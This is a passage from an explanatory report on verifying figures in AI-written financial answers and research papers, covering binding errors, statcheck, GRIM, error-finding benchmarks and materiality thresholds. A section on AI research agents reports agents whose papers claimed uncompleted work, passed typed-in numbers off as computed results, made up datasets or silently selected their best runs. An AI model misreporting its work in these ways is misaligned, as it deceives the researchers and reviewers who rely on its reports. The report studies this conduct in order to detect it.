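- **Binding:** Does the cited number belong to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the claim gives it?
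- **Support:** Is the source authoritative and up to date, and does it back both the number and its binding?

The value check would catch the transposed digits in Apple's $61,251 million. It would accept the sentences with the wrong unit, period or concept, because it ignores factors of a thousand and compares only the cited number. The binding check would catch those three errors. "Operating expenses fell 8.2%" might pass both checks, since neither compares the sign of a change with the true answer.

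Zhu and colleagues call a claim that passes the value check but fails the binding check a "right number, wrong account" error. Suppose that a model makes N claims that the program can score. For claim i, let Vᵢ be 1 if it passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and let Bᵢ be the same for binding. The error rate is:

Rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

The formula requires a value verdict and a binding verdict for each claim. If 90 of 100 claims pass each check, the rate could be 0% (the same ten claims fail both) or 10% (ten claims fail on value and a different ten fail on binding).

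### The Point72 group's 256 shares

In one question, GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022, including those reported by affiliated managers. It answered 256.

The model copied the number correctly from a Form 13F, but those 256 shares were the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares across three filers, about 11,000 times as many. The claim passed the value check but failed on entity, scope and support. Comparing 256 with the right answer would also expose the error, but it wouldn't show an editor that the model had used one firm's report for the whole group.

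The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) helps explain why these reports are easy to misread. A manager can list some of its holdings on its own form and leave the rest to another manager's form. When one form covers several large managers, a numbered list identifies them, and a number in Column 7 links each row of shares to its managers. Anyone adding up a group's holdings has to find all the relevant forms and check these numbers.

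The unit can also change without a label beside the figure to show it. Managers rounded values to the nearest thousand dollars until 3 January 2023 and to the nearest dollar after that. The filing date decides which rule applies, so a correction to a report for early 2022 is in dollars if the manager filed it after the change. Some corrections replace the original report, while others only add holdings to it.

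Models made similar errors with ordinary company filings.

| Wrong part | What the model reported | What it should have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within one year, $4,892 million | All debt due within one year, $4,955 million |
| Period | Part of Microsoft's long-term debt, $7,832 million, from a first-quarter report | The figure for the end of fiscal 2026, $9,227 million |
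| Unit | $0.54 million, from a JPMorgan Chase table of deferred compensation | $542, because the table was in dollars |

The ExxonMobil figure is 1.3% too low because it leaves out $63 million of bank loans. A check with a 2% tolerance would accept it even if the check compared it with the right answer. The JPMorgan figure is about a thousand times too large.

### Results for three models

Zhu and colleagues put all 540 questions to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The percentages below are shares of scored claims, except in the last row.

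| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed the value check | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed the binding check | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Passed the support check | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Right number, wrong account: all questions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Deferred compensation | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
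| Form 13F | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| Share of all failing claims | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

The models rarely miscopied a number. Most claims that failed any of the three checks used the right number with the wrong meaning. The published percentages imply that 403 claims failed the binding check and that the value check missed all but nine of them.

The results for financial statements are the closest to Apple's case and much better than those for Form 13F. Even so, at the rates for Claude and GPT-6 Astra, a report with 200 figures would contain one to four that looked right but meant something else.

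Claims about group holdings were the hardest to get right. About 91% passed the value check, but only 42% to 49% passed the binding check, depending on the model. When the question was about a single manager's position on the same form, 88% to 100% passed. In one case, Claude reported Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the holding of the whole Prudential group, which held 28,526,203.

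The models may have rarely added up group holdings. In 24 of the 60 group questions, no other member had shares that counted, so the main filer's own holding was the right answer. If the claims were spread evenly across the questions, a model that always reported that holding would have been right 40% of the time, only slightly less often than these models were. Half of the 172 group errors also equaled a single filer's own position.

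### How much comes from the test's design?

The high error rates on Form 13F partly reflect how Zhu and colleagues chose the questions. They favoured managers whose filings contained traps, such as amendments and shared holdings. Two of the 12 question types, on group holdings and on a manager's three largest positions, produced 285 of the 394 "right number, wrong account" errors. Without those two types, the rate falls to 1.4% for Claude, 0.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.1% for DeepSeek.

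Limited search also made the task harder. Each model could make up to six searches, each returning five passages. In a separate test with standard search phrases, this was enough to find all the evidence for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about the three largest positions. A model that doesn't find the right row may use the closest one it found.

A model could also decline to answer. Claude and GPT-6 Astra each declined about 17% to 18% of the requested items, compared with 3% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's higher error rate may come partly from answering when the others would not. The scoring program also left 4% of GPT-6 Astra's claims unscored and 37% of Claude's, mostly because it had no recorded fact for the source Claude cited. These differences make the table a poor basis for ranking the models.

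The label "right number, wrong account" is too broad as well. If a model copies its inputs and does the arithmetic correctly but its result differs from the reference answer, the program counts the claim as a concept error. DeepSeek, for example, answered a question wrongly because it overlooked Jefferies Financial Group's largest position, a fund, but it correctly calculated that one of Jefferies's positions in Alphabet had grown by $243.54 million. The program compared that figure with the change in the fund position.

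Mismatched calculations like this account for 179 of the 394 errors. Without them, the share of failing claims with a "right number, wrong account" error falls to 72% for Claude, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for DeepSeek. The share is still more than half for every model, so the main finding holds, but it is weaker.

The reference answers depend on judgement too. Only 22 of the 216 rules come from an outside authority, and the other 194 are the team's choices. For example, the answers to nine of the 12 questions about long-term debt include the part due within a year, which some analysts would leave out. Accepting only the preferred answers, and not the listed alternatives, changed the binding pass rates by at most half a percentage point, but that test covers only the alternatives the team had thought of.

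Reading a figure by the official rule can give the wrong answer if the filer didn't follow that rule. For 13 quarterly reports, share prices suggest that the manager used a different unit from the one the SEC required. The reference answers follow the SEC's rule, so NumTrace could mark a model's answer wrong for correcting the manager's mistake.

Each model answered each question only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The group questions cover only nine groups, and allowing for that, Claude's binding pass rate on them could be from 29% to 68%.

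### Checking the scoring program

An early version of the scoring program understated Claude's performance. Zhu and colleagues examined 224 of the failures it had reported and found that 172 were scoring errors, such as treating a refusal as a missing answer. Fixing the program raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same answers. They tuned it only on Claude's answers, so the other two models' results are a fairer test of the program.

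A financial analyst with seven years' experience then compared 360 claims with the original filings. The analyst's verdicts, weighted to represent all scored claims, gave a binding pass rate of 88.0%, close to the program's 90.6%. But about 20% of the claims the program failed on binding should have passed, and about 5% of those it passed should have failed.

On group holdings, the program mostly erred in the models' favour. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled group claims that had passed the program's binding check, and accepted only one of the 59 that had failed it. The true pass rate on these questions may therefore be lower than 42% to 49%. The analyst had seen verdicts from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

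### The same errors in investment memos

Similar errors appear when models write ordinary reports instead of answering difficult questions. An investment practitioner who closely read some of the 1,440 AI-written memos in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* found memos that treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing, or swapped neighbouring rows in a table of company forecasts. The paper gives no count of these errors and shares an author with *NumTrace*, so it is weak independent confirmation.

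The paper reproduces a memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024. The memo's section on the latest quarter gives the company's net sales as $39.7 billion and its building materials sales as $52.8 billion. Sales from one product line can't exceed the company's total, so the second figure almost certainly covers the full year. A check that only searched the filing for $52.8 billion would miss this problem.

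### Checking what a number refers to

Similarity scores don't help with this problem, because a number from the wrong row leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Comparing the figures directly with those in a reference answer is more useful. In NumTrace, this would have rejected 337 of the 374 "right number, wrong account" claims that had a numerical reference answer. The other 37 gave the right value from the wrong evidence. In one, a model took a 50% limit on deferred pay from Apple's fiscal 2024 proxy statement instead of the fiscal 2022 one. The limit was the same in both, so the mistake would not mislead a reader about it, but it would have if Apple had changed the limit.

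NumTrace did not test model judges. The models that misread the group holdings are the kind developers use as judges, so a judge might well accept the 256 shares too. A developer could ask the judge to list the cited number's entity, concept, period, unit and scope before comparing the number with the sentence. This might help, but it needs testing.

An expert reader can make the same mistake by ticking off each number that appears in the filing. Knowing a form's rules seems to help, since the analyst caught group errors that the scoring program had passed.

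Recomputation handles the Apple sentence well if the program looks up the concept before the value, as VeriFin does. FinGround may be less reliable, because Guo and colleagues do not list the concept among the fields it matches, and $27,601 million matches a real cell in Apple's table in other respects. The program must also get the binding right, as some of VeriFin's false alarms showed. To check group holdings, a program would need rules for combining Form 13F reports, because XBRL tags do not cover them. NumTrace's scoring program can't do this check because it needs the reference answers in advance.

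Verification marks could make the problem worse. Suppose a model writes "Operating expenses rose to $27,601 million" and tags the number with the record for selling, general and administrative expense. Under Solatorio's protocol, the number gets a badge because it matches its record, even though the sentence is false. Hovering over the badge would reveal the source, but the study of basketball summaries suggests that readers may still miss the error. The software could instead print the record's label beside the number, so that readers would see "selling, general and administrative expense" next to a claim about total operating expenses.

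## Can the figures in a scientific paper be checked the same way?

Science has no equivalent of XBRL, so a researcher can publish a mean or a percentage with no support beyond the sentence or table that contains it. A reader with only the paper can check whether its numbers agree with each other, which was enough to expose the missing zero in the black-plastic study. Checking whether the numbers match the experiment requires the data, code or logs, and even those may not show steps the researchers took but didn't record.

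### Recomputing p-values

Statcheck, a free program, checks p-values in psychology papers. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result "significant" if its p-value is below .05.

Many psychology journals use American Psychological Association (APA) style, which puts the numbers for each test in a fixed order, as in "t(28) = 2.20, p = .013". The 2.20 measures the size of an effect relative to the noise in the data. The 28, called the degrees of freedom, depends on the number of participants. Together they determine the p-value, which here should be about .036, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

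Statcheck converts an article to plain text, searches for results in this format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It allows for rounding, so it accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, but the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives .0498. Statcheck calls an inconsistency "gross" if the recalculated p-value is on the other side of .05 from the printed one. The .013 above is not a gross error, since .036 is also significant.

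According to the program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, statcheck shows only that the numbers disagree. The p-value may be right and one of the other numbers wrong.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program could read 258,105 results, in 16,695 of the articles. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* reports that 49.6% of those articles had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency, while 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly so. The rates per article are much higher because the typical article had 11 results, each of which could be wrong.

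### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

The statcheck project also posted automatic reports on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers. Two of the reports concerned papers by Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist, who replied in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016). In one paper, statcheck had read 86 of the 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In the other, it had found one real mistake and raised 16 false alarms.

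Most of the false alarms came from a statistical correction. When data break one of a test's assumptions, researchers can multiply the degrees of freedom by a number between 0 and 1, which raises the p-value. They usually print the corrected p-value beside the original degrees of freedom, so the two don't match even though both are right. For example, statcheck flagged "F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053" because the uncorrected p-value is .038. Statcheck would not have flagged the result if the paper had wrongly omitted the correction and reported .038.

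Nuijten and colleagues had expected few such cases, because only 96 of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers in his own collection. (He also gives the size of their sample as 37,717 articles instead of 30,717, an error that checking p-values would not catch.) In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), statcheck's developers conceded that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but maintained that corrections did not explain the high error rates in psychology.

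The developers put statcheck's recall between 85.3% and 100% and its overall accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on the settings. The statcheck website still gives the accuracy figures. Schmidt reanalysed their data and got a recall of only 52%. He also calculated that only 60% of the program's flags were right.

The two estimates of recall differ mainly in which tests they include. Statcheck did not recognise 435 of the 1,120 tests in the data. It correctly flagged 29 results, raised 19 false alarms and, by Schmidt's estimate, missed 27 errors. If five of the missed errors were in tests that statcheck had read, its recall on those tests would be 29 out of 34, or 85.3%, which matches the developers' lowest figure. The other 22 or so errors would then be in tests it could not read. Schmidt's figure is more useful to an editor who wants to know whether a whole paper is free of errors.

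The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because about 95% of the tests were consistent, so a program that flagged nothing would have been about 95% accurate. Statcheck flagged 7.0% of the tests it read in this sample, but only about 5% were inconsistent, so the 9.7% in the large study may also be too high.

The argument has continued, most recently in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024). But even Schmidt thought the program useful for authors checking a manuscript before publication, since they know which corrections they applied. It is much less suitable for automatically judging other people's papers.

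### Means that cannot exist

The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") needs even less information. Suppose that 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper gives the mean as 5.19. The mean must be a whole number divided by 28. A total of 145 gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19.

With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur, so a random wrong ending has a 72% chance of being impossible. The test detects fewer errors as samples grow, and with 100 or more answers every two-decimal mean is possible. It also cannot check quantities such as reaction times, which need not be whole numbers.

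*The GRIM Test* reports results for 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 had means that the test could check. Of these, 36 had at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 had more than one.

Some of these means may have been correct. If one of the 28 people had skipped the question, a total of 140 from 27 answers would give a mean of 5.19, and the paper would have a correct mean but a wrong or incomplete sample size. As with statcheck, someone has to ask the authors or look at the data to find out which number is wrong.

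Both methods resemble the fixed rules for company accounts, such as checking that assets equal liabilities plus equity. They need little computation, and a reader can see why a number passed or failed, but they cover only a few kinds of number. Invented data with correctly calculated means and p-values would pass both.

### Errors that authors later acknowledged

A language model can look for a wider range of errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this with SPOT, their dataset of 91 real errors in 83 papers from ten fields. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and 32 of the errors led to retractions. SPOT excludes errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code.

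Only 22 of the 91 errors, or 24%, were mainly about reported numbers. Eighteen were values that differed between the text, tables and figures, and four were statistical reporting errors. Most of the rest were faulty equations or proofs (37) and duplicated images (27).

OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the listed errors, and the next best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10.1%. Only 6.1% of the errors o3 reported were on the list. These figures imply that o3 reported about four errors per paper.

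The measured precision may be too low, because Son and colleagues counted any error a model reported as a false alarm if it was not on their list. They thought the models were highly unlikely to have found other real errors, but a later audit of published papers makes this assumption doubtful.

### An audit of 2,500 published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or calculations. Another run of the model tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

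Human experts, who were the researchers themselves, examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They drew the sample from papers in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake, so this precision may not hold for every paper. Still, the result suggests that unacknowledged mistakes are not rare in published papers. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the experts judged about a third of the confirmed ones potentially serious.

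To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them overall and 62% of those in tables and figures.

Only 9.3% of the reported mistakes were in tables or figures, about four for every ten papers, while 54% were in mathematics. Numbers in the text can also be wrong, as in one paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool and apparently got the right size from its training. That might work for a well-known dataset, but not for a measurement that appears only in the paper under review.

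### Planted errors and newer models

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a deliberately hard test. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 insert errors into machine-learning papers, each undermining one of the paper's main claims. They then discarded errors that the model that inserted them could easily spot, which removed more than 90% of GPT-5's. The final set has 713 altered papers with one error each.

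Five models read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages for each, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, but its list included the planted error in only 39.1% of the papers, and its first choice was correct in only 9.0%. It listed about 8.5 passages per paper, most of which did not concern the planted error. Some of these may have contained real mistakes, but Xi and colleagues did not measure that.

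The easy errors are missing, so the 39.1% does not estimate how many ordinary errors GPT-5 would find. FLAWS is also a weak test of checking figures, because the instructions asked for "a core conceptual flaw" rather than a slip.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested small changes to formulas and numbers, such as a reversed sign or a wrong calculation. They planted four kinds of error in papers from eight subjects, including economics, genomics and physics. GPT-5.5 reviewed 24 of the papers in two ways, either reading each paper in one go or working through it passage by passage with OpenAIReview, a program that keeps a running summary of definitions and claims.

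| Planted error | Found in one reading | Found with OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67% | 85% |
| False claim | 67% | 83% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60% | 70% |
| Small change to a formula or number | 46% | 47% |
| All errors | 60% | 72% |

The errors most similar to a wrong figure were the hardest to find, and the running summary barely helped. Some of them may not have been real errors. The researchers inspected 40 planted errors by hand and judged seven invalid or ambiguous, and most of those were altered numbers or empirical claims. But a changed number can also be hard to detect because the sentence still makes sense.

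Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision in this experiment. They also released a public version of OpenAIReview that used a different model, and users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason and classed 109 as false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these votes are weak evidence of the overall false-alarm rate.

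Finding an error is even harder when part of the paper is missing. In Litvak's test of psychology papers, the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For one of them, he had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

It is hard to say how much models have improved on real errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) concludes that a single call to a model would have caught more than half of 29 SPOT errors, all in equations and proofs. That is far higher than o3's 21.1%, but o3 had already found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors when given four attempts. None of the 29 errors was a mismatch between reported values.

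### Papers written by AI agents

An AI agent can run experiments on a computer and write up the results itself. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper cannot tell whether the experiments took place. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives the example of an agent that invents all its ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. An AI reviewer could not detect this from the text alone.

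The agent's files make a better check possible. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up and had to submit a paper, code and logs. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared the paper, code and logs using criteria that the scientists had reviewed. A paper failed the integrity check if it failed any criterion.

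| Agent | Papers that failed the integrity check (of 15) | Papers with numbers that contradicted the records (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed, and 85 (63%) contained numbers that contradicted the records. The paper did not match the code in 90 cases, and 68 papers reported work that the agent had not completed. Outright cheating was rare; only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the program had calculated them.

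Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier test, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results on roughly 80% of tasks. That figure includes badly done experiments as well as invented numbers, so it does not measure fabrication alone.

GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers, which could explain some of its lead. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers. It also found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so favouritism is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed only 6. The ranking of the companies seems more reliable than the pass rates.

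A simple internal check would have found inconsistencies in the benchmark's own report. Its results table shows DeepSeek meeting 51.76% of the criteria for the scientists' research directions, but a later section gives 52.55%. That section also calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent to pass any integrity checks, although the table shows three. It refers to 105 papers in places, so the text probably dates from before the researchers added two agents. These mistakes do not affect the counts above, but SPOT's 18 data errors involve the same kind of mismatch.

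### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number that contradicts the records may have come from the wrong place in them rather than been invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, people labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the agents' papers and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and only 6 had no source. After weighting to represent all the numbers in these papers, about four in five of the unsupported ones came from the wrong place.

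| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline method |
| An average over three runs | One of the three runs |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

These are the scientific version of the "right number, wrong account" errors in answers about company filings. Even the six numbers without a source may not be fabricated, because some came from earlier papers and others may be results the agent calculated but never saved.

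Searching the files for each number would catch few of these errors, because the files contain thousands of values and even a wrong number usually matches one of them. Such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

*Beyond fabrication* therefore presents a program that also compares labels. For each number, it collects the words around it in the paper (C) and the words attached to a matching value in the files (E). The score is the number of shared words, adjusted for how many words there are:

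Score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Suppose a sentence has six relevant words, a file entry has four, and they share three. There are seven different words in all, so the score is 3 / √(7 × 6), or 0.46. The program requires a score of at least 0.12. To guard against a chance match, it then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.4573 or 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583, and accepts the reported number only if it scores higher than all of them.

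In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched a file entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, and the program accepted it. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries. The best match, a setting from a configuration file, scored only 0.11, so the program did not accept it.

The table compares this program with a plain search and with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the people. It covers 129 labelled numbers that the researchers had not used to adjust the methods.

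| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Labels and nearby values | 51 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and the program agree | 51 | 1 |

Combining the two gives the safest "accept" verdicts but leaves almost half of the supported numbers for a person to check. Treating those as errors would be unfair, because people could trace 57% to 72% of the numbers that the program had not accepted across the two samples of papers.

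The program also has to search the agent's files for the numbers after the paper is finished. Systems described earlier avoid this search by having the model attach each number to a label or a line of the log as it writes. That seems better for a new system, but a program like this one can check papers from agents that keep ordinary files.

### When an AI system summarises research

A summary is easier to check than a paper in one respect, because it can be compared with the paper it summarizes. But the same binding problem arises. The experiment with ledgers of facts showed that a summary of a clinical trial can reverse the result even though all its numbers appear in the evidence.

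A checker would need to know which treatment, outcome, group and time each number belongs to. A trial may report one outcome at both 6 and 12 weeks, just as a filing gives a total for each of two years. The numbers have no standard labels for these details, so a program has to rely on the wording of the table or use a language model.

A summary can also copy a mistake from the paper. One that gave the dataset size as 30 million pairs would match the paper but be wrong by a factor of 100.

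### Would machine-readable results close the gap?

The methods for company filings carry over best when a paper supplies every input to a standard formula. A program can recompute a p-value from a test statistic as reliably as it can add Apple's two kinds of expense. In psychology, APA style works somewhat like XBRL for this one kind of result, because it fixes the order of the numbers. Statcheck found results it could read in 85% of the articles in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, but in only 24% of the psychology articles from the Public Library of Science. Nuijten and colleagues note that the second group may have contained fewer tests or followed the format less closely.

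Publishing more data files would help, but results from AI agents suggest that files alone are not enough. In the papers by Claude Opus 5.5, 99% of the numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's result files, yet the program in *Beyond fabrication* could trace only 14% of them to a suitable label. For GPT-6 Astra, it could trace 76%. Part of the gap for Opus 5.5 may come from sentences crowded with numbers, which the program has trouble processing.

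To be as useful as XBRL, a tagging system for papers would need to record what each published result measures, along with its dataset, method, run and kind of statistic. If the file had marked 0.0453 as a standard deviation from another run, a program could have rejected it as the new method's error. A fixed list of statistics, such as mean and standard deviation, would be fairly easy to agree on, but the rest would be harder. Companies report many of the same concepts every year under the SEC's rules, while researchers often measure something because nobody has measured it before.

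AI-written papers are probably the best place to start, because their experiments already run on a computer, which can save and label every result as it is produced. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) recommends that journals require the logs and code for such papers and audit them. It found that AI systems sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the data they had been given, without mentioning this in the papers they wrote. A reviewer could discover that from the logs but not from a table of results, however well labelled.

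For the same reason, the record has to include the runs that the paper leaves out. *Beyond fabrication* cites a study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. Every number was real, so the paper would have matched a perfectly labelled file that contained only the selected runs.

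## How large must an error be to matter, and what do missed errors cost?

Checks differ widely in how large an error they allow. VeriFin would reject "$62.2 billion" for Apple's operating expenses, although that is a normal rounding, while the check in *ScientistOne* accepts any number within 5% of the logged value. An error's size is a poor guide to where developers should set this limit.

### Small errors with large effects

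Writing "about $62 billion" for Apple's $62,151 million leaves out $151 million, or 0.24%. Nobody would value Apple differently because of it.

Suppose a company has sales of $1,000.0 million and expenses of $999.5 million, which leaves a profit of $0.5 million. A summary that gives the expenses as $1,000.5 million overstates them by $1 million, or 0.1%. But a reader who subtracts that figure from sales gets a loss of $0.5 million. The same error is 200% of the profit, so its size as a percentage depends on which figure it is compared with.

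In research papers, too, a small error can matter more than a larger one. With 28 degrees of freedom, a t of 2.04 gives a p-value of .051 and a t of 2.05 gives .0498, so an error of 0.5% in t can make a result "significant". Changing a p-value from .31 to .33 is a bigger error, about 6%, but would not change the conclusion. The evidence is practically the same at .051 and .0498, so the harm comes from the convention of treating .05 as a dividing line.

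A figure may have nearly the right digits but the wrong direction. In *AgenticFinBench*, a test by Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), Kimi K3 wrote that shares in the toy maker Pop Mart were up 16.6% for the year, although the data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

### Materiality and the 5% rule of thumb

Accountants have argued about small errors for much longer than AI researchers have. The main US guidance is the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). In its opening example, errors overstate a company's net income and earnings per share by 4% each ($0.02 per share). Management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%.

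The SEC's staff accept a 5% threshold as a first step in judging whether an error matters, but write that relying on any percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An error matters if a reasonable person would be quite likely to care about it, given everything else that person knows.

The figures in the example imply that the company earned $0.50 a share but reported $0.52. If analysts had expected $0.51, the error would hide the fact that earnings fell short of their forecast. Hiding such a shortfall is one of nine factors that the staff say can make a small error material. Others include turning a loss into a profit, masking a change in a trend, keeping a company within the terms of a loan and raising its managers' bonuses. An error in a small division may also matter if management has told investors that the company's future depends on that division.

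Another factor is whether the item can be measured precisely or is an estimate. This factor gives little excuse for miscopying a filed figure in a summary, because the right value is known exactly.

The staff also tell companies to consider errors together. Suppose a summary overstated Apple's sales by 1% and understated its total costs by 1%. Each figure would pass a check with a 1% tolerance, but the operating income calculated from them would be about $140.0 billion instead of $133.1 billion, which is 5.3% too high. Accounts that materially overstate revenue are also misleading, even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged.

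Companies sometimes argue, conversely, that an error above 5% of earnings is immaterial because earnings were unusually low that year. Even so, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024), experts who discussed the SEC's materiality bulletin 25 years after its publication saw no need to rewrite it, though they thought companies might need better training in applying it.

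The bulletin applies to AI-written summaries only by analogy. It contains the staff's views and is not an SEC rule. According to a note in the Federal Register (1999), it gives no definitive guidance on materiality outside financial statements.

The bulletin also doesn't allow companies to leave small errors uncorrected. US law separately requires public companies to keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", whether or not an error is material. The SEC staff accept that insignificant errors from the normal running of a company's systems will generally not break this rule, but say a company is unlikely to be acting reasonably if it leaves an error it could correct with little cost or delay.

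Correcting $61,251 million to $62,151 million in a draft takes seconds, so immateriality is a weak reason to leave a known error in an earnings summary. Materiality is more useful for deciding which of a check's warnings an editor should review first.

### Fixed tolerances

Researchers who test language models usually set one tolerance for every figure. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a set of questions whose answers are almost all numbers, allows no deviation by default, so an answer of 543.1 million is marked wrong if the true value is 543 million. *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, allows 1%.

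The table applies these two tolerances and the 5% tolerance from *ScientistOne* to four statements. The last two statements are invented. In the fourth, analysts had expected earnings of $2.00 a share.

| Statement | True value | Error | 0% | 1% | 5% | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's expenses were about $62 billion | $62,151 million | 0.24% | Reject | Accept | Accept | None |
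| Apple's expenses were $61,251 million | $62,151 million | 1.4% | Reject | Reject | Accept | Probably small |
| The company's expenses were $1,000.5 million | $999.5 million | 0.1% | Reject | Accept | Accept | A profit looks like a loss |
| The company earned $2.00 a share | $1.99 | 0.5% | Reject | Accept | Accept | A missed forecast looks like a success |

No percentage threshold would accept the first statement and reject the other three, because the third has the smallest error. Rounding the true value to the precision of each statement does separate them. Apple's expenses are $62 billion to the nearest billion, while $1.99 is already exact to the cent and doesn't match $2.00. A strict rounding rule is therefore better than a percentage for deciding whether a figure is right, but judging how much a wrong figure matters requires knowledge of the company.

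*FinLFQA* allows numbers to differ by factors such as 100, 1,000 and a million. Unless the program also checks the unit, it has the same gap as Solatorio's alias rule and would accept $62,151 billion.

Near misses, meaning wrong figures within 5% of the truth, are hard to catch even for a system designed to find them. Most of the ones FinGround missed were percentages off by up to 0.3 percentage points or amounts of money off by up to 2%. Guo and colleagues found that numerical thresholds caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points, which could mean about 17 more false alarms in a report with 200 correct figures. They conclude that a person should check every numerical claim when small errors could have material consequences.

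### Scores that weight errors by consequence

Several researchers have tried to build consequence into the score itself. The most detailed proposal for finance is in *AgenticFinBench*, which uses 230 real requests, such as analysing a company or planning an investment. Zhou and colleagues first give each answer up to 100 points for meeting a list of criteria written for that question. They then split the answer into claims, look for evidence against each one, and deduct points according to how much a false claim damages the answer:

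Score = min(cap, max(0, points earned − penalties))

For an answer that earned 92 points, one false claim would have these effects:

| Effect of the false claim | Penalty | Cap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves what the user asked for intact | 3 | None | 89 |
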